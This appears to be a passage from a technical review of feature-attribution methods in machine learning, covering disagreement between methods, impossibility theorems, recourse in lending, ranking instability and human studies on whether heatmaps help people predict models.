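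A robustness test can still penalise a correct explanation, because a network may reach the same output for different reasons. Under the capped function, a review with only "My" and a review with only "family" both score 1, and their attributions should differ. Kiourti and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the inputs to be close as well, but they can't exclude it. They also noticed that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did well on a deletion-based fidelity measure and badly on robustness, while SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest fidelity. They ask whether the two properties trade off, in which case the method with the most stable heatmaps could be the least accurate.

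There is also a deliberate kind of failure, since somebody can build a model so that its attributions hide a feature it relies on.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

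Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measurements and compared six methods on four datasets. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data:

- For a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants.
- For a classifier of news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.
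- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Some of these figures overstate how much the methods disagree, because two methods can pick the same 11 words in a slightly different order and still score zero for matching positions. The share of top words in common was higher, at 0.61 for plain gradients and gradient × input. The agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is less impressive than it looks, because both fit a linear model to on/off combinations of patches.

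A single method can also give different scores when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in satellite radar images, cites an earlier finding that the size of the grey square used in occlusion changes which parts of a picture the method highlights. Scores can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, in which decision trees, linear models and neural networks that made the same predictions often had different SHAP scores. Each set of scores may be faithful to its own model. The study covers only SHAP and yes/no predictions from tables, but it means that someone denied a loan could get different reasons from two equally accurate systems.

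Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that a method had a better theory or a more recent paper, about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

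Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five did not know what to do. These twelve people make up the 86% in the study's headline result, and with so small a sample the exact percentage means little. The other two would have measured fidelity, which is the most principled answer but still requires choosing between tests. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, describes users as still unclear about how to proceed.

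## What the impossibility theorems prove

Some questions defeat a whole class of attribution methods at once, so choosing carefully among them doesn't help. A model with one feature is enough to show this. Suppose a lender scores applicants by how much credit they already use, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is the amount that one particular applicant uses. Compare two models the lender might have:

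f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 4x − 3x².

Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the applicant's x = 1. A complete method's scores must add up to this difference of 1, and only one feature can receive it, so that feature scores 1 under both models. Integrated Gradients gives this score, as does SHAP with the same baseline.

The models nevertheless react in opposite ways when the applicant uses a little more credit. The slope of f at x = 1 is +1, so its output rises. The slope of g is 4 − 6x, which is −2 at x = 1, so its output falls. Model g is an ordinary one that rewards moderate use of credit and penalises heavy use. Someone who sees only the score of 1 can't know which model produced it, so they can't know whether using more credit would help.

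### From one feature to many

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features. Their theorem has three conditions. First, the method must be complete. Second, it must be linear in a narrower sense than usual: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then feature j must get the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Third, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input places little restriction on its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this third condition.

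Completeness and linearity together fix the score of every feature in such a sum:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(X′ⱼ)],

where X′ⱼ is the feature's value in the baseline and E takes the average if the baseline consists of several inputs. The score depends only on the output at the input and the average output over the baseline. Anyone constructing a counterexample can therefore give fⱼ any shape close to the input, then adjust it further away until the average produces the desired score. Doing this for every feature gives two models with identical lists of scores and opposite behaviour near the input.

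Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on tests. Take a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising feature j a little would raise the output. A person looks at the list of scores and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "no" among all the models for which "no" is correct. For any rule whatsoever,

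sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A person who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. Reading the scores can't improve on that total. For example, a rule that answers "the output rises" with probability 0.9 when the score is 1 is right about f 90% of the time and about g 10% of the time.

When Bilodeau and colleagues write "no better than random guessing", they are describing the worst models in the class, so the phrase doesn't imply that the scores mislead people half the time on an ordinary model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly says they proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and the theorem is about methods that have both. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) correctly says that models that behave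 identically around an input can receive arbitrarily different attributions, because they can differ elsewhere.

The same loss of information occurs when people delete whole words. Suppose one hotel-review model outputs 1 if the review contains "My" or "family", and another outputs 1 only if it contains both. For a review with both words and a blank baseline, each word's Shapley value is 1/2 in both models. But deleting "family" leaves the first model's output at 1 and changes the second's to 0.

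A model with ten features can give a different output for each of the 1,023 non-empty groups of features. Shapley values compress these outputs into ten numbers, so many different models have the same Shapley values. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes this to linearity, because adding a function whose Shapley values are all zero changes the model without changing its scores. The paper proves that, with three or more features, models with the same Shapley values can differ in which order of adding features back gives the best insertion curve. Ranking features by their exact Shapley values therefore doesn't guarantee the best insertion curve.

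### Shortcuts

An attribution score near zero does not show that a model ignores a watermark. Suppose the model's output is 4x − 4x², where x is the strength of the watermark, with 0 for none and 1 for the one in the picture. The output is 0 at both ends, so the watermark scores 0, as it would in a model that ignored watermarks, even though a half-strength watermark raises the output to 1.

A high score can also mislead. If the output is min(1, 5x), the watermark scores 1, even though making it slightly fainter or stronger would not change the output.

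In these one-feature examples, the score correctly gives how much the output would change if the watermark were removed, which is the difference from the baseline. It doesn't give the change for watermarks of other strengths. When features interact, as in the two hotel-review models, the score is no longer reliable even for removal.

### Recourse

Helping people find recourse, meaning a change they could make to get a better decision, is the use of attributions with the most direct legal backing. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people the "principal reasons" for denying them credit. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders typically compute SHAP or LIME scores and list the highest-scoring features in a letter.

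Suppose the lender in the opening example approves applicants whose output is at least 1.2. Under f, the applicant should raise x from 1 to 1.2. Under g, the same change would lower the output to 0.48, whereas cutting x to 0.8 would raise it to 1.28, enough for approval. The letter would list the same feature with the same score in both cases.

Separately from the theorem, Cheon and colleagues point out that attribution methods ignore what people are able to change. In one of their examples, a model uses two facts about an applicant, whether they are 60 or older and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. The most accurate model approves only younger applicants with the savings, so it would reject an older applicant no matter how much they saved. They call the explanations given to people in this position "reasons without recourse".

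On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations contained no feature that the applicant could change, on its own, to get approval. Some of these applicants could still have succeeded by changing two features together. The explanations may also have served the law's other purposes. An applicant who learns that age counted against them can't use that to get the loan, but may need it to complain of discrimination, and a feature with a wrong value can reveal a mistake in the lender's records.

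Scores that change smoothly with the input, as robustness tests require, also cannot always guide people to recourse, whatever method produces them. Suppose a lender rejects everyone whose value on some feature is between 0.4 and 0.6, and people can change the value by at most 0.15. Everyone in that range can get out of it, but a person at 0.44 must go down and a person at 0.56 must go up. A score whose sign always shows a way out must be negative at 0.44, positive at 0.56, and never zero in between. It therefore has to jump somewhere, and two nearly identical applicants on either side of the jump will get opposite advice.

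### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues also propose defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For example, running the model at x = 1.1 tests whether using more credit would help. The output is 1.10 for f and 0.77 for g, so one extra run of each distinguishes two models that no complete method could tell apart using a baseline of zero.

By the paper's formula, answering a question about one feature takes about five runs of the model, and answering a question about ten features takes about 20,000. The number grows so quickly because features can matter in combination. Testing every combination of ten features, with just three values for each, would take 59,049 runs.

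Five runs are fewer than most attribution methods need. Twenty thousand runs are practical for a small model of loan applications, but they would be slow and expensive for a large language model with a long prompt, and answering a question about every word in the prompt this way is infeasible. Sampling can also miss a narrow range of values in which the model behaves differently.

Cheon and colleagues apply the idea to lending. Their responsiveness score for feature j is the share of possible changes to that feature that lead to approval:

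μⱼ(x) = (reachable inputs that get approval) / (all reachable inputs),

where the reachable inputs are those the person could get to by changing feature j. Somebody first writes down the constraints. Age can't change at will, for example, and a longer account history comes with a higher age. Consider a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor whom the model rejects. Paying off one loan would still lead to approval in their example, paying off two would not, and paying off all three would, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor leads to approval, which gives that feature a score of 1, and age scores 0.

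An applicant would want to know this number, but it doesn't measure how large a change is needed. The applicant with a score of 2/3 might pay off two loans and be rejected again. If every feature scores 0, the applicant either can't change the decision or would have to change several features together. Cheon and colleagues recommend that lenders distinguish these cases.

These methods compute scores from the model's outputs alone, but only someone who can run the model can do the calculation. For a loan decision, that is usually the lender, and a rejected applicant has only the list of reasons in the letter. The theorem therefore matters most for people who receive scores secondhand, because someone with access to the model can check a guess about its behaviour in seconds by running it.

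### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't apply when the class of models is simple enough. In the logistic regression for hotel reviews, with a baseline of zero, dividing a word's score by its value gives the word's weight, which fully determines how the logit responds to that word. Some questions need only a weaker guarantee. If a lender has built its model so that the output can only fall as debt rises, it's clear without an attribution that less debt is better.

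Moving the baseline closer also helps, as the two credit models show.

| Quantity | f(x) = x | g(x) = 4x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| Complete score, baseline at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete score, baseline at 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| Gradient at x = 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Change in output from x = 1 to x = 1.1 | 0.10 | −0.23 |

With a baseline of 0.9, completeness forces the score to equal the change in output over a short step, so its sign now gives the right direction for both models. This depends on the step being shorter than the bends in the function. The new baseline would fail for a model that wiggles between 0.9 and 1, as the baseline at zero failed for g, and the user usually doesn't know how short a model's bends are.

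Several methods build on this idea. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which replaces missing features with values from a local reference population instead of the whole dataset. Gajewski and colleagues go further with VARSHAP, which adds random noise to the features, centred on the input, and scores each feature by how much the variance of the output falls when that feature is held at its true value. They report that the scores are resilient to changes in the rest of the data. Such changes can alter SHAP's scores for a patient even if the model's behaviour on that patient's group is unchanged.

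Because VARSHAP measures variance, its scores don't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the model's output. For a linear model with weight w, the score is −w² times the variance of the noise, so w = 2 and w = −2 get the same score. VARSHAP would show that g reacts more strongly than f around x = 1, but not that g falls while f rises. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know the direction of the effect. The user also has to choose how wide the noise is, and noise that is too wide brings back the original problem.

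The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, but that doesn't make them good. In the table, the plain gradient gives the right answer for small changes because that is what a gradient measures, but it would be useless for a large change. The theorem doesn't cover LIME either, and LIME did worse than SHAP on the lending data.

The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditional absence either. This method fills in missing features with values that are likely given the others, so it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores, which means it isn't linear in the narrow sense. But this exception is only technical, because with a single feature there are no others to condition on. If half of the lender's past applicants had x = 0 and half had x = 1, the average output would be 1/2 under both f and g, and conditional SHAP would give the feature a score of 1/2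 for both.

The paper gives two reasons to think the problem extends beyond functions like g, which may be rare among trained models. In its average-case result, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Even 25%, which is better than the worst case, would be hard to accept as an error rate for advice on a loan. In its experiments on eight datasets, using trained models that were not designed to make attributions fail, Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing.

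These experiments can't cover every model, and some models are close to linear around most inputs, where attributions should do well. But a list of scores doesn't show whether the model is close to linear. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the baseline and other assumptions with every heatmap. This would help a careful reader see what the scores measure, but the scores still couldn't be used to answer other questions.

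### Rankings of correlated features

Another theorem concerns retraining. The retrained model may be a different member of the Rashomon set, the group of nearly equally accurate models on which Rudin's case for simple models rests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the set contains every model whose average error on the training data is within ε of the lowest achievable, where the researcher chooses ε. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that if two features are perfectly correlated, the set can contain one model that relies on the first and another that relies on the second.

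Caraker and colleagues consider rankings of features by overall importance and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

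No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the class contains two models that order some pair of features differently. Suppose that one hotel-review model scores "my" above "family" and another scores "family" above "my". A complete ranking must put one word above the other, say "my" above "family". If it is stable, it uses the same order for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the four-line proof by computer.

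The theorem is about the set of models, so a company that trains a single model and keeps it can still produce a complete ranking that is faithful to it, and will get the same ranking every time if the calculation is exact. The theorem matters when the company retrains, or when an auditor trains a second model to compare. Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, found a problem that remains even with a single model and exact scores. Querying the model solves that problem, but the answers may not hold after retraining.

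Because the proof is so short, the important question is how often its condition holds. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98. They swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of all pairs of features, 37% were unstable, meaning that they swapped more than 10% of the time. Part of this instability came from computing the scores on different test data for each model. When the test data was held fixed, the share fell to 23%.

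They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 68% of the datasets. They call this figure conservative because 20 models often fail to detect a swap rate of 10%. However, they put the chance of detecting such a rate at 32% in one place and about 60% in another, so their guess at the true share is hard to use. The benchmark datasets may contain more correlated features than a company would leave in its own data.

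The ranking of correlated features is unstable only when the features are also about equally useful, so that the model's accuracy hardly depends on which one it relies on. In real data from the company Lending Club, three groups of features were correlated, but no pair was unstable because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. In the breast-cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.82 swapped places only 2% of the time.

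Caraker and colleagues illustrated the consequences with a lending simulation. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used. Each reason could still be faithful to the model that produced it.

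Their remedy, a method called DASH, averages the SHAP scores of many models, typically 25, and reports a tie when two features are too close to separate. They claim that 25 models bring the swap rate below 1%. This held on artificial data, but on the breast-cancer data the rate for perimeter and area was still 29.8%. It was zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was only one possible average and the ranking could not change.

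Averaging also changes what the attributions explain. In Hase and Shen's terms, the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. That suits a scientist who wants to know whether perimeter or area is linked to cancer, but a rejected applicant was turned down by one model. If that model relied on the bonus and ignored the salary, a letter that lists the two as tied would be stable but would still cite the salary, which played no part in the decision.

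## Do attributions help people predict a model?

The theorems describe the worst models in a class. People who practise with an ordinary model and see a few highlighted examples might still learn how it behaves, but only experiments can show whether they do. The usual experiment is simulation, in which participants predict the model's output.

### Designing a fair test

People can predict a model's outputs well without learning anything from an explanation, so a careless simulation test can make a useless method look good. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took four precautions against this.

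They separated the explained items from the test items, because an explanation can give away the answer. A LIME display often includes the predicted probability, so a participant who sees the display for a test review can read the answer from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine a method whose heatmap only encodes the predicted class. Participants would all get full marks without learning how the model works. In a counterfactual test, participants predict the output for an edited version of the input, so the explanation of the original input can stay on the screen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this kind of test for explanations of large language models.

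Hase and Bansal also chose film reviews so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, for positive and negative reviews alike. A participant who ignores the model and always gives the true label then agrees with it only 50% of the time, instead of 90% for a model that labels 90% of reviews correctly. For the counterfactual tests, the researchers chose edits that changed the model's output half the time.

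Their baseline without explanations used the same examples. Finally, participants had to answer every item. Letting them skip items they were unsure about would have favoured explanations that apply to very few inputs.

Hase and Bansal had the same people make predictions first without explanations, as a baseline, and then with them. Colin and colleagues objected that participants may improve with practice, so they assigned each participant to a single condition. They also added a group that saw uninformative heatmaps, which mark whatever catches the eye in a picture, regardless of the model. Any improvement in this group could only have come from heatmaps making people pay more attention. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they learned, so Colin and colleagues kept the latest training examples on the screen during the test. They excluded anyone who got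 an item wrong while its answer was still visible.

### Five explanation methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different method and dataset, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The models were two small neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 80.9% of test cases. The other predicted from a table of personal details whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year and was right on 83.5%.

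Of the five methods, only LIME was a standard feature attribution. Anchor gives a short rule, such as that a certain word almost guarantees the prediction. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits to the input, the last of which flips the prediction. Prototype replaces the model's last layer with one that compares the input to stored examples. It then shows the closest example and the words that mattered for the match. Composite combines the other four.

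In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for edited inputs, first without an explanation of its prediction for the original input and then with one. Before seeing explanations, students averaged 62.7% accuracy on text and 70.7% on tables.

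The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a change at least that large, in either direction, if the explanations had no effect.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (.834) | +11.25 (.014) | +5.70 (.197) | +5.25 (.309) |
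| Anchor | +1.71 (.704) | +5.01 (.234) | +0.86 (.869) | +5.66 (.140) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (.421) | +1.68 (.711) | −2.64 (.566) | +9.53 (.032) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 (.756) | +5.27 (.271) | −0.92 (.876) | +2.48 (.667) |
| Composite | +3.80 (.486) | +0.33 (.952) | −2.07 (.618) | +7.36 (.122) |

Two of the 20 changes are significant at the usual threshold of p < .05: LIME on tables and Prototype in counterfactual tests. If no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 would be significant by chance, and it would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. With 20 independent comparisons, the probability of two or more significant gains would be about 9%. These comparisons are not independent, because the last two columns sort the same responses in another way. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .0025 for all 20 and .005 for the ten in the first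 two columns, and neither result is significant at either threshold.

LIME's gain on tabular data is therefore promising but needs to be replicated. It is the largest change in the table, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. The experiment was also too small to show that the other methods don't work. For LIME on text, the interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

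Some of the gain in the counterfactual tests may come from practice. Scores rose with all five methods, by 6 points on average, compared with 0.2 points in the forward tests. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement between the rounds to the explanations, but students answered the same questions in both rounds, and no group repeated them without explanations.

One item shows how an attribution can help. The model called a review positive that began "Pretty much sucks" and later mentioned a funny moment. The edited version changed "sucks" to "bothers" and kept the funny moment. LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one, so it was reasonable to expect the prediction to stay positive, and it did. Three of six answers were right before the explanations and five of six afterwards, counting students who saw LIME or Prototype.

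In another review, changing three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", flipped the prediction to negative. LIME had given five words weights below 0.04 each, while the constant in its linear model was 0.91. The three changed words were among those five, and their weights gave no indication that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw the explanations.

### Learning from the model's answers

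*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations on a visual question answering model, which answers written questions about pictures. Each of 280 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

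Showing workers the model's actual behaviour after each practice guess greatly improved their predictions. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose by 13 points from 62.7%, and their accuracy at predicting the exact answer rose from 21.3% to 51.1%. Workers noticed that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. They also learned that it could not count people precisely and relied on the general layout of the scene.

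Adding explanations made no significant difference to how well workers predicted the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried attention maps over the picture and the question, Grad-CAM heatmaps, and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. They showed these with feedback, during practice only, and to workers who had received no feedback. In some conditions workers could see the explanation for a test picture during the test, which should have helped them if the explanations revealed anything about the model's behaviour.

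The heatmaps did contain some information about the model's failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap predicted failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and standard image features. People evidently either could not extract this information or could already get it from the picture and the feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

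Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, but the group that received only feedback in this study comes close to providing that comparison. It is also the closest to the comparison that Casper's argument calls for, between people who use attributions and people who look at ordinary outputs. In this experiment, all of the improvement came from seeing the outputs. However, the model dates from 2016, and its answers followed such strong patterns that 50 examples revealed many of them. Explanations might help more with a model that has fewer obvious patterns.

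A recent experiment on tabular data had a similar outcome. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. One group saw SHAP scores and another saw only the model's price. Two other groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the house that would lower the model's price by a set amount. One version gave a single value for each feature and the other gave a range.

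After 20 houses, participants predicted the model's price for 20 new ones before seeing it. No explanation made their predictions significantly closer to the model's price than the control group's. After each guess, every group saw the true price and the model's price, and the groups with explanations saw those too, so the control group could again learn from the model's outputs. Participants earned £1.50 for about 25 minutes, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered carelessly, which would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

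Arora and colleagues also found little benefit from attributions in the simulation part of their hotel-review study.

### Where heatmaps helped

The best evidence that attributions can help people predict a model comes from Colin and colleagues, who recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five pictures with the model's label, predicted the label for seven new pictures without any heatmap, and repeated this twice with fresh pictures. There were three tasks:

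- A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, because the researchers had trained it on biased pictures.
- Another sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart, so people had to find out what the model had noticed.
- A standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to understand its mistakes.

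Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of a method after K training examples as

Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them),

so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The table gives the overall score across the three sessions, with bold for gains over the group without explanations that were statistically significant.

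| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the first task, people who had studied Grad-CAM's heatmaps predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time by the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen only pictures and labels. The researchers had balanced the pictures so that the classifier was right on half of them, so participants could not have reached this accuracy by recognising huskies.

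The best method depended on the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods on the husky task but tied for the most useful on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a gradient map shows a large area, such as a snowy background, as scattered dots but works well for fine details, such as the veins or edge of a leaf. SmoothGrad was the only method with significant gains on both tasks.

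None of the methods helped people predict how the network would classify the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes. This fitted the failure better than the faithfulness or complexity of the heatmaps, neither of which could explain it. They interpret this to mean that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. Most people can guess the rule from a highlight on the snow behind a wolf, but a highlight on a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether the network responds to their shape, their width or something else.

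This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly a contrast between three tasks that also differed in other ways. If it were the whole explanation, methods that name or illustrate the pattern should do better on the foxes. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods with 465 people, using an adapted version of the protocol. The paper's own method, which looks for image regions whose removal switches off a particular internal feature of the network, was 25% better than no explanation for huskies and wolves. No method beat the group without explanations on the foxes, but that group was already right 84% to 89% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

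Geng and colleagues also noticed that earlier work with this protocol had used statistical tests without checking their assumptions. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the scores of good groups bunch up near the top instead of following the bell curve that the tests assume. This is most likely to affect results close to the significance threshold, such as SmoothGrad's p = .034 on the huskies, while a 21-point gap like Grad-CAM's would probably still be significant.

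The usefulness of explanations for tabular data also seems to depend on the task. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two global surrogate models as explanations, a list of feature weights and a small decision tree. The 340 participants predicted a small neural network's output and chose changes to the input that would alter it. The weights helped most on a dataset about wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree's rules helped most on a less linear dataset about mushrooms. This may explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights reached opposite conclusions. Participants did worse at choosing changes than at predicting, probably because they had to work backwards from the explanation.

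### Does a more faithful heatmap help more?

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by their scores on faithfulness tests, assuming that a more faithful heatmap is more useful. Colin and colleagues checked this with the deletion test and found no clear link between a method's faithfulness and its usefulness, and a hint that more faithful methods were less useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar mismatch in a study by Kares and colleagues. In that study, the best of three methods depended on whether they were judged by faithfulness tests, people's performance or people's own ratings.

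These comparisons can't show that faithfulness is irrelevant. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how blurry or cluttered their heatmaps look, and deletion scores are a doubtful measure of faithfulness. People may also recognise the animal regardless of the heatmap. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, Baer and colleagues created an artificial task in which they could set exactly how correct a heatmap was.

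The 200 participants looked at jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into classes A and B. Each curve had 200 points of random ups and downs, with a peak added for class A or a valley for class B. The added shape covered 30 points at a random position and was hard to find without help, because the random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap over the curve showed where the added shape was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on the screen during the test without revealing the answer.

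Each participant belonged to one of four groups. In the first, the highlighted region matched the added shape. In the others, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the shape, without otherwise changing how the heatmap looked. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's label after each guess, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would score 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

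| Correctness of heatmap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% heatmaps than with perfect ones, and 16.5 points lower with 55% heatmaps. It was also 8.1 points lower with 70% heatmaps than with 85% heatmaps (p = .006). All three differences remain significant after correcting for the study's five planned comparisons.

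The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. That interval includes both no loss and a loss of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20, which Baer and colleagues had decided in advance would be meaningful. Between 70% and 55%, the estimated loss was only 1.9 points, and the data ruled out a loss of 10 points.

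They interpret the results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which more errors make no difference. But accuracy was already close to the level of guessing at 70%, so the data would look much the same if accuracy had fallen steadily with correctness until it reached that level.

At 55%, the researchers had moved the highlight by only about 14 of the curve's 200 points, and it still covered more than half of the shape, so someone who already knew the rule could probably still have applied it. The harm seems to have come during practice, when participants had to work out the rule from highlights that covered part of the shape and part of the random curve beside it. Only the group with perfect heatmaps rose clearly above guessing during practice, by about the seventh curve.

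Perfect heatmaps helped only some people. The 51 who saw them split into people who predicted very well, with 23 scoring 80% or more, and people who did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. So worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

#### Ranking methods by faithfulness

These results support using a faithfulness test to reject methods, because a heatmap that often highlights the wrong place makes a simple rule nearly impossible to learn. The results give much less support to using the test to rank the methods that remain. For example, there is no evidence that people will predict a model better with a method that scores 0.90 on a benchmark than with one that scores 0.85.

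Detecting such differences would take large experiments. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, enough to detect a gap of 8.6 points in accuracy with 80% probability. Detecting half that gap would take about four times as many people. Accuracy in the group with perfect heatmaps also varied more than they had expected, which made the comparison with 85% harder.

Nobody knows where real methods fall on this scale. The best of the five methods that Zhou and colleagues tested placed 69% of its attribution inside the regions that mattered. That can't be compared with the 70% in the study of curves, because the regions were larger and the measure was different. But it is no reason to assume that current methods are near the top of the scale, where small errors might be harmless.

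More than half of the people with perfectly faithful heatmaps still scored below 80%. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured regions and never mentioned the curve. Clearer instructions or a better display might help such users more than a better attribution method.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. The errors were all sideways shifts, while real attributions can be noisy or biased in many ways. The simulated AI was always right and followed a simple rule, so the test was easier than it would be with most real models.

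### Prediction as a measure of understanding

In the group with perfect heatmaps, 23 people predicted the AI's labels correctly at least 80% of the time. Of these, 12 described the right pattern, 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. With 85% heatmaps, 17 people described the right pattern, but 9 of them predicted the labels correctly less than 80% of the time.

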